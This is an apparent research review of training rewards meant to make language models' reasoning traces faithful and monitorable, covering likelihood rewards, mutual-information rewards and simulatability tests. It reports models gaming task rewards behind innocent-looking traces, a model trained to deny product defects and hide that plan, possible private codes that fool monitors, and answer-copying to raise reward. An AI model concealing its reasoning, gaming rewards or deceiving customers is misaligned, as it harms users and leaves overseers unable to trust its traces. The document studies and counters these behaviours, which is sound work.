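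| Training reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 49.5% | 48.0% |
| Average token probability | 54.3% | 52.3% |
| R3 | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| R3 with rubric gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| R3 with rubric gate and selected prompts | 63.7% | 57.6% |

For the last row, they kept only 16–18% of the prompts, mostly those whose reference tokens varied most between traces.

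These gains show that the outputs improved, and the gate checks only outputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that R3 can reward a flawed trace if it happens to make the reference more probable. In another version, they inserted the model's own answer between the trace and the reference before calculating the reward. The results barely changed (57.5% and 54.3% for R3 alone). A likelihood reward therefore doesn't necessarily distinguish reasoning from a first draft, and a trace could score well just by containing much of the text.

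### Working backwards from a finished text

Wang, Que and colleagues use a reference text to construct a trace instead of rewarding one. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) describes a search for the trace that makes an existing good text least surprising:

z* = the trace z with the lowest perplexity(y | x, z)

A language model first writes a rough plan for the reference text. The search then takes one segment of the plan at a time and prompts the model for more detailed alternatives. It keeps the alternative that gives the reference text the lowest perplexity, or the original segment if none is better. This continues until the perplexity reaches a target or the search reaches its step limit. The model has access to the reference text while writing the alternatives, although its instructions discourage copying. The instructions also encourage phrases such as "Hmm...maybe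 I can..." to make the reasoning seem more human.

The researchers produced 20,000 traces this way for texts that included stories from an online writing forum and passages from classic literature. They added existing reasoning examples in mathematics, code and science, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write the trace first and then the text. On writing benchmarks, the model scored close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and sometimes higher.

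A constructed trace has no obvious process to be faithful to. If a novelist wrote the text, no model process produced it, and the novelist's thinking is unknown. The search produced the trace, but the trace doesn't describe the search. It might include "Wait, that's a bit too straightforward" about a plot idea that nobody considered and rejected. At best, the trace describes a process that could have led to the text.

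The trained model differs because it writes each new trace before its output. Its training examples pair each text with a plan that helps predict it, so the model may well learn to follow its plans. Cutting or editing those plans would test this. Its moments of apparent doubt need a separate test, because the model learned them by imitation, like the reflections in Liu and colleagues' training examples.

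### When the trace disappears

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the main likelihood rewards on short and long references. The researchers used two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, neither of which is a dedicated reasoning model. The short references were answers to mathematics problems from MATH and DeepScaleR. The long references were answers to general instructions from Alpaca and mathematical proofs from NuminaProof. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned each model to predict the reference directly from the prompt, without a trace.

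On the mathematics problems, all the likelihood rewards did about as well as an ordinary reward for correct answers, or slightly better. For example, when Llama always chose its most probable next token, it solved 43.3% of the MATH problems after log-probability training and 42.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. With random sampling, ordinary reinforcement learning did better, by 41.4% to 34.7%. But the correct answer had a perplexity of only 2.2 after log-probability training, compared with 13.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning. This is because the logarithm heavily penalizes complete certainty in a wrong answer, while a reward for correctness alone does little to discourage it.

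On the long texts, the probability reward mostly failed, as the 200-token example would suggest. The log-probability reward worked, and was the only kind that did well on all four datasets. But it did no better on long texts than fine-tuning without a trace, and the traces nearly vanished:

| Model and data | Trace length before | Trace length after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Perplexity after fine-tuning without a trace |
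|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 tokens | 9 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 tokens | 5 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, instructions | 134 tokens | 14 | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, instructions | 84 tokens | 17 | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

These lengths include the tags around the trace, and the length is also 5 for the models fine-tuned without a trace. Average token probability and JEPO shortened the traces similarly, although JEPO left 34 tokens in Llama's traces for proofs. The remaining text is too short to explain a proof or a piece of advice, though it isn't false.

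Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain how the shrinkage starts. They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and found that, for the same problem, longer traces tended to make the reference less probable. The untrained models also predicted the reference better straight after the question than after a trace of their own. The reward therefore favoured short traces from the start. On mathematics problems, the traces shrank at first but grew back as the models learned to use them, whereas on long texts they stayed short.

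The researchers suggest two possible reasons for this difference. Useful long traces may take longer to learn, because it is hard to tell which of their many tokens helped. But then rewarding longer traces should have helped, and it didn't. Alternatively, a model writing a long text may not need a separate trace, because it can reason inside its layers as it writes. An answer of a few tokens leaves little room for that. The researchers propose testing this with datasets whose answers range from short to long.

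They also tried three ways to preserve the traces:

- **Staying close to the original model.** A stronger penalty for drifting from it kept the traces longer but made the references less probable.
- **Penalizing short traces.** They subtracted points for every token below a minimum length, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens. This had the same drawback.
- **Getting the model used to traces.** They first fine-tuned Llama to write the reference after its own traces, without training the traces themselves. Later training on proofs then left traces of about 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched fine-tuning without a trace.

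Tang and colleagues got a better result with JEPO, which predicted unseen proofs better than ordinary fine-tuning did in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that this training ran about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Traces may therefore eventually become useful for long texts, but training would take much more compute.

Xu and colleagues' models did not lose their traces either. On paragraph revision, the average combined length of trace and answer rose from about 900 tokens to 1,900 with their full method and 1,700 with average token probability alone. On medical questions, it rose from about 800 to 1,200 with either method. Their model was larger and could already reason at length, and their updates changed only the reasoning, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues' updates also taught the model to write the reference.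 If a model can learn the text directly, a trace is less useful. Tang and colleagues compared training on proofs with and without the second part of the update, and measured how well the model predicted the proofs. Tracking trace length in the same kind of comparison would test this explanation.

### Reaching someone else's text

Even a long and useful trace need not reflect how the model reached its own output. A likelihood reward has the form R(x, z, y), where y is the reference, so it does not depend on the model's own output o. Suppose a trace argues that three months is too long for a cold, which makes the doctor's referral more probable, but the model then tells the patient to rest at home. The trace gets the same reward as if the model had recommended a specialist.

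The reward can still encourage one part of faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning influences the output. A trace that makes the doctor's reply more probable has changed what the model is likely to write. Reinforcing such traces could make the output depend more on the reasoning, especially if the model can't learn the reply directly.

But the same reward can discourage traces that disclose an influence. Suppose the friend's remark about acupuncture makes the model more likely to recommend it. One trace discloses this influence, while another omits the remark and discusses only the symptoms. The doctor's reply recommends a specialist and doesn't mention acupuncture, so the disclosure probably makes that reply less likely. If the reply's log-probability is −130 after the first trace and −120 after the second, training favours the second, even if the remark affects the model's own advice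 equally in both cases.

A reward based on a single reference text can also undervalue good outputs that differ from it. When Tang and colleagues trained a model with ordinary rewards for correct mathematics answers, its accuracy on new problems rose but the reference answers did not become more probable, because the model was finding correct answers that took a different form. Advice and stories can vary far more. Xu and colleagues suggest averaging over several references, which would make the reward fairer to other good outputs but still wouldn't compare the trace with the model's own output.

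*Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (Sun, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports this separation in models that find objects in images. A user might ask for something to hold soapy water, and the model reasons about which object would work, then draws a box around it. Training that rewarded only the box made the boxes more accurate. But in 15.8% of the newly correct cases, the model had chosen a different object in its trace from the one it boxed, 2.4 times the rate before training.

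They first added a likelihood reward, the average token probability of the correct answer after the trace. They recognized that this reward ignores the answer the model actually gives, so they also added a term that connects the two:

R = (overlap − 0.1) × average token probability of the correct answer

The overlap runs from 0, when the model's box misses the object, to 1, when it matches exactly. If the trace gives the correct answer an average token probability of 0.8, the term is 0.48 for an overlap of 0.7 and −0.08 for a complete miss. The trace now gets a high score only if it makes the correct answer likely and the model's box also overlaps the object well.

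Computing this term requires a correct box, and the advice to the patient has no equivalent. Sun and colleagues considered scoring the probability of the model's own answer instead, which requires no reference. They rejected this because, after a trace, that probability mainly reflects whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, so it would also reward confident mistakes. That is a serious flaw in a measure of accuracy, but a test of faithfulness has to allow for wrong answers and examine the link between the trace and the model's own answer.

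## Can training reward the link between the reasoning and the model's own output?

To reward the link between the reasoning and the model's own output, a score has to compare how probable an output is after its own reasoning trace with how probable it is after other traces. A high probability after its own trace doesn't show that the trace contributed anything, because an output such as advice to rest and drink plenty of water may be probable after any trace, or after none.

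Conditional mutual information measures this link by how much, on average, the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for a reader who already knows the prompt. Suppose a model answers a patient's prompt by recommending a specialist half the time and rest at home the other half. If the trace always shows which reply will follow, the mutual information is 1 bit. If both replies are equally likely after every trace, it is 0. It is also 0 if the model always recommends a specialist, because the prompt alone predicts the reply.

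### Scoring an output under other traces

The reward in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* requires no extra responses, because GRPO already samples a group of n traces and outputs for each prompt. The model calculates the probability of each output after its own trace and after every other trace in the group. The reward for response i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log ((p(oᵢ | x, z₁) + … + p(oᵢ | x, zₙ)) / n)]

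where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in the output.

Suppose a group has two traces, and the first led to a 20-token output. If the output's log-probability is −20 after its own trace and −21 after the other, the logarithm of the average probability is about −20.38. This is 0.38 below the log-probability after its own trace, or 0.019 per token. If the log-probability after the other trace is −40 instead, the difference is 0.69, or 0.035 per token. The gap between the two log-probabilities is 20 times as large, but the reward less than doubles.

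The reward levels off because the average includes the output's own trace. Even if the output were impossible after every other trace, the average would still be 1/n of its probability after its own. The reward therefore has a ceiling:

rᵢ ≤ (log n) / |oᵢ|

With two traces and 20 tokens, the ceiling is 0.69 / 20, or about 0.035, so the second example has already reached it.

Long texts get close to the ceiling very easily. Suppose each token of an output is on average only 2% more probable after its own trace than after any of 15 others:

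| Output length | Total difference in log-probability | Share of the ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.4 | 13% |
| 100 tokens | 2 | 60% |
| 300 tokens | 6 | 99% |

A difference that small could come from a trace that sets only the tone or a few headings. A trace that also explains the medical advice could hardly score higher. Once every response in a group is near the ceiling, differences in reward come mainly from length. A 200-token reply would get 1.5 times the reward of a 300-token one, so training would favour traces that lead to short replies.

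Larger groups raise the ceiling slowly and require much more computation. Doubling the ceiling for a group of 16 responses takes a group of 256, and scoring every output under every trace then takes 65,536 calculations instead of 256. It might be more practical to score a few features of the reply, such as whether it contains a referral, instead of its exact wording.

Short answers leave more room below the reward's ceiling. *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a later study with the same two lead authors, measured the reward on exam questions with answers of roughly 19 tokens. In groups of 32, a trained model's traces reached about 54% of the ceiling. No one has yet measured how close traces for long replies come to it.

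### Information that does not help a reader

Let Y be a property of the output that a reader cares about, such as whether the reply recommends a specialist. The mutual information between trace and output then splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first part is the information the trace carries about the referral, and the second is the information it carries about everything else in the reply, including the wording. Training can raise the total by increasing only the second part. A trace must therefore carry some information about the output to help predict a property of it, but that information may not be enough. In a long reply, most of it may be about wording.

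The reward also does little to encourage disclosing an influence that affects every response. Suppose the friend's remark leads the model to recommend acupuncture in all its replies. Acupuncture is then equally probable after every trace, so mentioning the friend earns no reward. If only 60% of the replies recommend acupuncture, a trace can earn reward by showing that this reply will be one of them. But "I'll suggest acupuncture" shows this just as well as a sentence that also mentions the friend's influence.

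The first experiments added the mutual information reward to a task reward and a reward for satisfying a monitor. They covered coding, mathematics, and translating theorems into the proof-checking language Lean. Without the mutual information reward, models learned to exploit flaws in the task reward while writing innocent-looking traces. On two of the three tasks, this happened even when models weren't rewarded for satisfying a monitor. With the mutual information reward, the monitor remained accurate on coding and mathematics.

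The results for theorem translation are more relevant to open-ended tasks, because no program can fully check with little compute whether a translation preserves the theorem's meaning. Exploitation fell in theorem translation but did not disappear. Mutual information and monitor accuracy were only weakly related during training, with rank correlations between −0.42 and 0.33 depending on the rewards, compared with 0.93 on coding under monitor pressure.

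### Discouraging private codes

Mutual information doesn't depend on what a trace means. If a model always reasoned toward rest before giving a referral, and toward a referral before advising rest, the mutual information would be as high as if its reasoning matched its advice. A model could also develop a private code, such as starting a trace with "Okay" before a referral and with "First" before advice to rest. The first word would predict the advice perfectly, but a reader who didn't know the code would learn nothing from it.

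The version in *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace. It compares the model being trained with a copy from before this training, using a measure called the χ² divergence:

χ² = sum over outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability

If the original model recommends seeing a specialist 90% of the time and resting 10% of the time after a trace beginning with "First", training would have to reverse these percentages to make the code work. That gives a divergence of about 7.1, whereas raising the specialist recommendation from 90% to 95% gives only 0.03. The main experiments allowed a divergence of between 0.4 and 1, far less than the code would require.

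A penalty on the overall mix of replies would not have the same effect as the penalty on individual traces, because the model could keep recommending a specialist in 90% of all replies while changing which traces led to them. Even the penalty on individual traces doesn't restrict which traces the model produces, so training could still favour hidden patterns that already influenced the original model's outputs.

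The second change concentrates training on the least informative traces. The researchers cap the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile, so in a group of 16, roughly the top four responses receive the same reward. Making an already informative trace even more informative then brings no benefit. The full objective is

[reward for the less informative traces − β × (χ² − ε)] / (1 + β)

where ε is the allowed divergence. Training raises β when the divergence exceeds ε and lowers it when there is room to spare. The mutual information part updates only how the model writes traces, and the penalty updates only how it writes outputs.

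Unlike the first version, this one uses no task reward or monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. Some researchers still object to rewarding traces at all.

### Revealing behaviour or replacing it

Training can make a trace more predictive of the model's output in two ways. Suppose the model recommends acupuncture because of the friend's remark, but its trace discusses only the symptoms. Training could lead it to say in the trace that it is following the friend's suggestion, and still recommend acupuncture. *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls this revelation. Training could also lead the model to conclude from the symptoms that the user should see a specialist, and to recommend one. This is replacement, because the advice changes along with the trace. Nothing in the reward itself favors one over the other.

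Both seem to have happened in a test on customer-support replies. The starting model was a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B that earlier training had taught to deny known product defects and hide that plan in its traces. In each scenario, the model had internal engineering data and a customer asked whether a certain defect was known. The evaluation used 200 new scenarios, 107 of them with a real defect, and four replies to each. Recall in the table is the share of false denials that a monitor identified from the question and the trace alone:

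| Training | Mean trace length | Denied the defect | Refused or evaded | Monitor recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 124 tokens | 55.6% | 27.1% | 39.5% |
| Full method | 122 tokens | 24.5% | 0.8% | 93.1% |
| Reward for longer traces | 374 tokens | 15.8% | 67.1% | 38.8% |
| Without the focus on less informative traces | 119 tokens | 31.1% | 0.5% | 67.7% |
| Without the χ² penalty | 325 tokens | 0% | 0% | no denials left |

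The share of replies that admitted the defect rose from 17.3% to 74.6%, so admissions replacing denials accounted for much of the improvement. The higher recall applies only to the remaining denials, which could have been the easier ones to detect. But among scenarios that produced denials both before and after training, recall rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, which suggests that training also made denials somewhat easier to detect.

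The full method left the length of the traces almost unchanged, so longer traces don't explain the result. The size of the drop in denials is less certain, because the figures average two runs that differed considerably, and denials had fallen to 14.1% after 500 steps before rising again by step 700. The prompts also asked for a yes or no, so most of these replies were much simpler than medical advice.

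Removing the penalty eliminated denials, which suggests that the penalty helped preserve some of the unwanted behaviour. But on graduate-level science questions, removing it lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 27.4% and made the traces nearly four times as long.

A coding experiment tested replacement more directly. Its starting model often wrote programs that worked only for the visible tests, while its traces described general solutions. Training with the full method raised the share of correct programs from 11% to 49%. When the starting model wrote code from the trained model's traces, it solved 47.6% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% from its own traces. The trained model solved 48.2% from the same new traces. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the traces, and the two models turned the same traces into working code about equally often.

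The same exchange would work for advice. A researcher could give the trained model's traces to the original model and compare the two models' referral rates. If the rates matched, training would have changed the model's reasoning but not what it recommends given the same reasoning.

### Replies to harmful requests

The best evidence on free-form text comes from three sets of harmful requests: HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model separately on each, starting from an ordinary version whose traces nobody had degraded. A monitor then read a new request and the opening of a trace, and predicted whether the reply would be safe. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to safe and unsafe replies, so guessing scores 50%:

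| Requests | Unsafe replies, before → after | Monitor's balanced accuracy, before → after | Monitor's balanced accuracy after a reward for longer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7% → 19.0% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 58.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1% → 22.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 64.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9% → 22.8% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 61.4% |

A linear probe on the model's activations also became more accurate on all three. The SORRY-Bench result is the clearest sign of revelation, because the share of unsafe replies barely changed while the monitor improved.

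When the model was asked how to record conversations secretly, only one sampled reply was unsafe before training, and only one after it. But the monitor's predictions improved from 7 correct out of 35 to 30 out of 34, as legal and privacy objections appeared earlier in the new traces. A reader of the old traces would often have expected the model to help.

These tests used only 60, 94 and 135 requests, respectively. The HarmBench gain is large enough to be fairly convincing. In another analysis of the same models, accuracy on StrongREJECT rose by 3.9 points, but each of the two figures has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could explain that gain.

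The results for ethical judgments are weaker. GPT-OSS-20B read people's accounts of their own conflicts and decided whether the writer was in the wrong, answering A for yes or B for no. The researchers divided each trace into spans of about eight sentences and sampled 50 continuations at each boundary. They counted a span as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

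After training, the share of traces with at least one consequential span rose from 15% to 18% (95% interval for the change, −3 to 10 points). When the prompt contained a cue favouring B, it rose from 24% to 32% (0 to 16 points). The traces also roughly doubled in length, which gave each one more chances to contain such a span. The proportion of spans that were consequential fell from 7.3% to 4.3% without the cue and from 8.6% to 5.9% with it, so training may simply have made the model write more.

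### Longer traces and copied answers

A longer trace has more room for useful information, so the researchers also compared traces of similar length. On the three sets of harmful requests, the monitor remained 7 to 10 points more accurate on the trained models' traces. A reward for length alone worked in one case, where earlier training had shortened a model's traces. This reward restored the missing reasoning at least as well as the mutual information reward, though with longer traces.

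A model could also take a shortcut by copying its reply into the trace. In the coding experiment, 35% of the trained models' traces contained a copy of the program. Removing the copies lowered the monitor's recall only from 37.4% to 35.6%, still far above its 1.4% recall for the starting model. On the harmful requests, at most about 3% of the trace openings contained a copy, and removing the copies barely changed the monitor's accuracy.

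However, the detector for harmful requests counted only exact copies of a complete reply, so it would miss a trace that contained most of the reply in slightly different words. That form of copying is probably more common in advice and stories.

The incentive to copy may be modest. On science questions, replacing whole traces with the final answer raised the recalculated reward by less than 3%, while keeping the reasoning and adding the answer at the end raised it by 5%. For long replies, the reward's ceiling limits the benefit further. If a rough plan earns 99% of the maximum, copying out the reply can add only the last 1%.

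A model that knows about the reward might still copy its answer into its reasoning. The first study trained GPT-OSS-120B with three prompts. The answer appeared at least twice in 3.8% of traces with a normal prompt, 55.1% with a prompt stating that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and 26.0% with a prompt describing the formula and how to exploit it. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of responses, and the researchers saw no meaningful difference in mutual information. But their estimates were 26% and 14% higher with the two prompts that described the reward, so the copying may have raised the reward slightly.

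### Did the traces gain influence?

The researchers also calculated CIR, the truncation score from the work on outcome rewards, for one property of the output. In customer support, that property was whether the reply gave the right answer about the defect. CIR rose from 0.034 to 0.094 after training, which means that cutting the trace short changed the outcome more than before.

On the harmful requests, they tracked whether the reply was unsafe. CIR stayed about the same on StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench, and fell from 0.041 to 0.015 on HarmBench. The monitor had become better at predicting whether a reply would be safe, but the traces had no more influence on the reply's safety than before.

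This may be because the mutual information reward counts the trace's effects on every word of the output, while CIR counted only effects on safety. The reward does measure influence, since exchanging one trace for another and recalculating the probability of the output is an intervention on the trace. But training could have strengthened the link to the wording without strengthening the link to the decision. There may also have been little influence to gain, since Ri and colleagues found that models usually settle whether to refuse within the first fifth of the trace.

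The traces were misleading less often after training. Among HarmBench trace openings that led to safe replies, the share containing a plan to comply with the request fell from 69% to 24%. The decrease was much smaller on the other two sets, from 51% to 44% and from 64% to 59%. A judge also found that complete traces agreed with the reply slightly more often after training on HarmBench and StrongREJECT, but no more often on SORRY-Bench.

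This is stronger evidence of monitorability than of faithfulness, though the researchers cautiously interpret it as greater faithfulness. A trace that no longer includes a plan the model won't follow is more accurate about what the model will do, but its stated reasons for refusing could still be wrong.

### Closing the direct path from prompt to output

Another way to strengthen the link is to change how the model learns from a reward. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, GRPO generates and scores responses as usual, but the update limits how the model can learn to answer directly from the prompt. The researchers tried four methods:

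- **Blocking attention.** During the update, the answer's tokens can't attend to the prompt's tokens, so the model has to predict the answer without looking at the prompt directly.
- **Blocking gradients.** The model still attends to the prompt, but training doesn't reinforce those connections. Gradients are the signals that determine how each weight changes.
- **Learning only from the trace.** Only the positions of the trace's tokens contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
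- **Disturbing the prompt.** Training alters the model's internal representation of the prompt in the direction that most disrupts the update, so that the model learns to rely on it less.

The first method creates a mismatch because the prompt is in the model's context when it writes the answer but not during the update. The second method avoids this.

The researchers tested these methods on arithmetic with hints, code repair and competition mathematics. Models disclosed their shortcuts more often in their reasoning traces, and in some settings they also followed wrong hints less. All three tasks had automatic checks, but the methods don't depend on how the reward is produced, so they could also work with a preference model that scores advice.

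However, advice may depend on the direct path more than arithmetic does. A good reply to the patient uses many details from the message, including how the patient described the symptoms. If these details could reach the output only through the trace, the trace would have to repeat much of the message, making it longer without explaining the recommendation any better. The two blocking methods also use memory that grows with the square of the text's length, so long replies would require a lot of memory.

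Measuring success is also difficult. To check their metrics, the researchers compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89% of its traces, and a DeepSeek model did so in 54%. A gradient-based metric correctly indicated that Qwen3-8B's answers depended more on its traces, but a metric that compared the answer with and without access to the trace ranked the two models in the wrong order.

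### Scrambling the steps

A reward can also test how an output depends on its own trace by changing the trace. Cutting it short or inserting mistakes changes the information it contains, so the output may respond to the lost or false information instead of the reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, keep every step and change only the order. Let ℓ(z) be the average log-probability of the output's tokens after trace z, calculated by a frozen copy of the starting model. The score is

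F = ℓ(original trace) − average of ℓ(scrambled traces)

They treat each line of the trace as one step and use only step orders that differ substantially from the original. Within each GRPO group, they rank the correct responses by F and give the highest-ranked ones a bonus and the lowest-ranked ones a penalty, while incorrect responses get neither. Because the frozen model calculates the score, the model being trained can't raise it by giving its traces a new private meaning.

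Google's Gemma-3-4B was trained on two kinds of puzzle and tested on five others. It solved 46.8% of the new puzzles when trained with CRoS, compared with 43.8% with the best competing reward and 41.8% with an outcome reward alone. The three-point lead over the best competing reward amounts to only 15 of the 500 puzzles. Adding CIR to the reward left the model at 34.2%, below the 37.0% it achieved before any training. This was a less encouraging result than in the earlier experiments with CIR, where accuracy stayed about the same.

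CRoS also did better on hint tests. When a hint changed the answer, 34.0% of its traces acknowledged the hint, still a minority but more than the 20.2% for the strongest alternative.

The bonus depends on knowing which answers are correct. For advice, a researcher could give it only to replies that a preference model scores highly. But order may matter less in advice than in a puzzle. A trace might list the duration, the sneezing and the lack of a fever on separate lines, and each could affect the reply. If the lines have the same effect in any order, CRoS would score the trace near zero. A final line stating the recommendation would hide even more of their effect, because the frozen model could still predict the reply from that line wherever it appeared.

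### Depending on having a trace

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, report a case in which rewarding dependence on the trace didn't increase it. Their assistant follows a group conversation and repeatedly decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right at only about 13% of decision points, for example when the group has accepted a wrong deadline. They trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

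R = correctness × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where dependence is 1 if finishing the trace leads to a different decision from cutting it short, and 0 otherwise.

Across the tests, the model trained this way performed about the same as the untrained model and one trained for correctness alone. Even the dependence that the training rewarded did not increase. Three models trained with the same correctness reward differed from each other more than models trained with the two different rewards did, so comparing a single run of each would have been unreliable.

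A control experiment suggests that the measure was flawed because disrupting a trace could change the model's decisions regardless of what the trace said. Cutting traces short changed many decisions, but replacing the removed part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without any reasoning, the untrained model spoke at nearly 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and disrupting the trace pushed it back towards speaking.

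The trace's content did have some effect. Decisions made after the first half of a real trace were closer to the original decisions than those made after filler, by a modest but statistically reliable amount. But the reward couldn't separate this effect from the much larger effect of having an intact trace. Mendi and Bent suggest that a model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of a trace without depending more on its content.

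That explanation is possible but unproven, especially since the rewarded dependence never increased. GRPO may also have had too little training signal, because a group provides none when all eight responses to a prompt choose the same wrong action. This should happen less often with advice, since open-ended replies vary more than a choice between speaking and staying silent.

Mendi and Bent recommend building future rewards on comparisons that control for format. For the patient, a researcher could cut the trace in half and sample replies, then replace the remaining half with filler and sample again. Only the difference in referral rates between the two sets would count towards the reward. The mutual information reward already has a similar control because it compares each trace with other complete traces. CRoS has one too, because scrambling keeps every line. But complete traces can differ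 in tone as well as in reasoning, and over a 300-token reply, a difference in tone alone may earn nearly the full reward.

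## Can another reader use the reasoning to predict the model, and can that be rewarded?

A reader who understands how a model reached its advice to one patient should be able to predict what it would tell a slightly different patient. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which a trace or explanation allows such predictions. Researchers can check a prediction without an answer key by sending the model the changed question and reading its reply.

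### Predicting yes or no

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reader could use a model's explanations to predict its answers to questions with two possible answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich that contains bacon, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is mostly Muslim and that people there rarely eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to get there, but it said no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, so a judge could easily have approved it.

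To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write new questions related to it. Readers then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none and calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = share of questions that the model answered as the reader predicted

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

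Generality matters because an explanation can be precise but apply to almost no questions. The explanation "humans don't eat meat" would let a reader predict the model's answers to more questions than "Muslims don't eat pork" would.

Readers sometimes have to add their own knowledge to an explanation, which can make a consistent model look inconsistent. If the explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, a reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will conclude that pigs can use them. A model that hasn't learned that pigs are omnivores will answer no, which lowers the explanation's precision even though the model followed it.

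GPT-4's traces had a precision of 81% on yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. When the researchers made a model defend the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test detects misleading explanations. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02), so training on human approval may do nothing to make explanations more predictive.

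### Predictions the reader could make anyway

A precision of 81% sounds high, but a reader can often guess the second answer from the first. If a model thinks one patient has heart disease, it will probably think the same of a patient who differs only in age. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have other models predict each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

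gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. A negative gain means the explanation misled them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) use the same two-step design, and the second includes human readers.

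Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the paired cases differed in at most two details. Explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, and the conclusion also held when readers saw reasoning traces instead. Random variation in a model's answers explains some of the shortfall. Qwen3-32B's explanations produced a gain of 36%, but a reader who always knew the model's most likely answer could have reached only 78%.

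Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The replacements produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another model's explanations produced about nine tenths of the gain without access to how the original model reached its answer, so a good score on this test can come mostly from sensible reasoning about the case.

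In 5% to 15% of cases, an explanation led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. With the genders reversed, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

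### Counting the parts of a free-form reply

Each of these tests has two possible answers. For free text, Chen and colleagues suggested showing the reader the model's real output among several fakes and asking which output fits the explanation. This works only if the fakes differ from the real output in exactly what the explanation predicts, so someone has to write them carefully.

Limpijankit and colleagues avoid fakes by splitting the explanation into atomic units, which are single pieces of information, and looking for those units in a new output. For medical advice they use separate units for details about the patient and for suggested steps. GPT-4 Turbo extracts the units, writes new patient messages and replies to them. A message counts as simulatable if every patient detail in the explanation appears in it. The scores are then

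precision = suggested steps that appear in the new reply / suggested steps in the explanation

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of simulatable messages

Suppose the explanation for the patient with nasal discharge cites the discharge, the sneezing and the duration of over three months. It suggests a specialist visit, an endoscopy, a bacterial culture and a saline rinse. A new patient has had a runny nose and constant sneezing for four months, and has recently adopted a cat. All three details are present, so the message is simulatable. If the model recommends a specialist, a saline rinse and an allergy test, two of the four suggested steps appear and precision is 0.5. The allergy test doesn't affect the score. If three simulatable messages have pairwise similarities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, the average is 0.80 and generality is 0.20.

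Student annotators checked the messages and replies, with these results:

| Task | When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | after the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions | after the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Each row covers at most 15 explanations with three new inputs each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The medical scores are less reliable than the others because GPT-4 Turbo made far more mistakes when splitting the medical explanations. It usually missed a detail, but once it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when the explanation proposed it as a cause. Only 52 of the 90 new medical messages contained all the required details, compared with 74 of 76 news articles.

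As a sanity check, Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its original explanation when it answered the new inputs. Precision rose to 1.00, so the method can detect when a reply follows the explanation. They conclude that the low medical scores reflect the model's behaviour and not a fault in the test. But the check can't rule out that GPT-4 Turbo extracted the wrong units from the explanation, because a model that follows the whole explanation will include whichever units were extracted.

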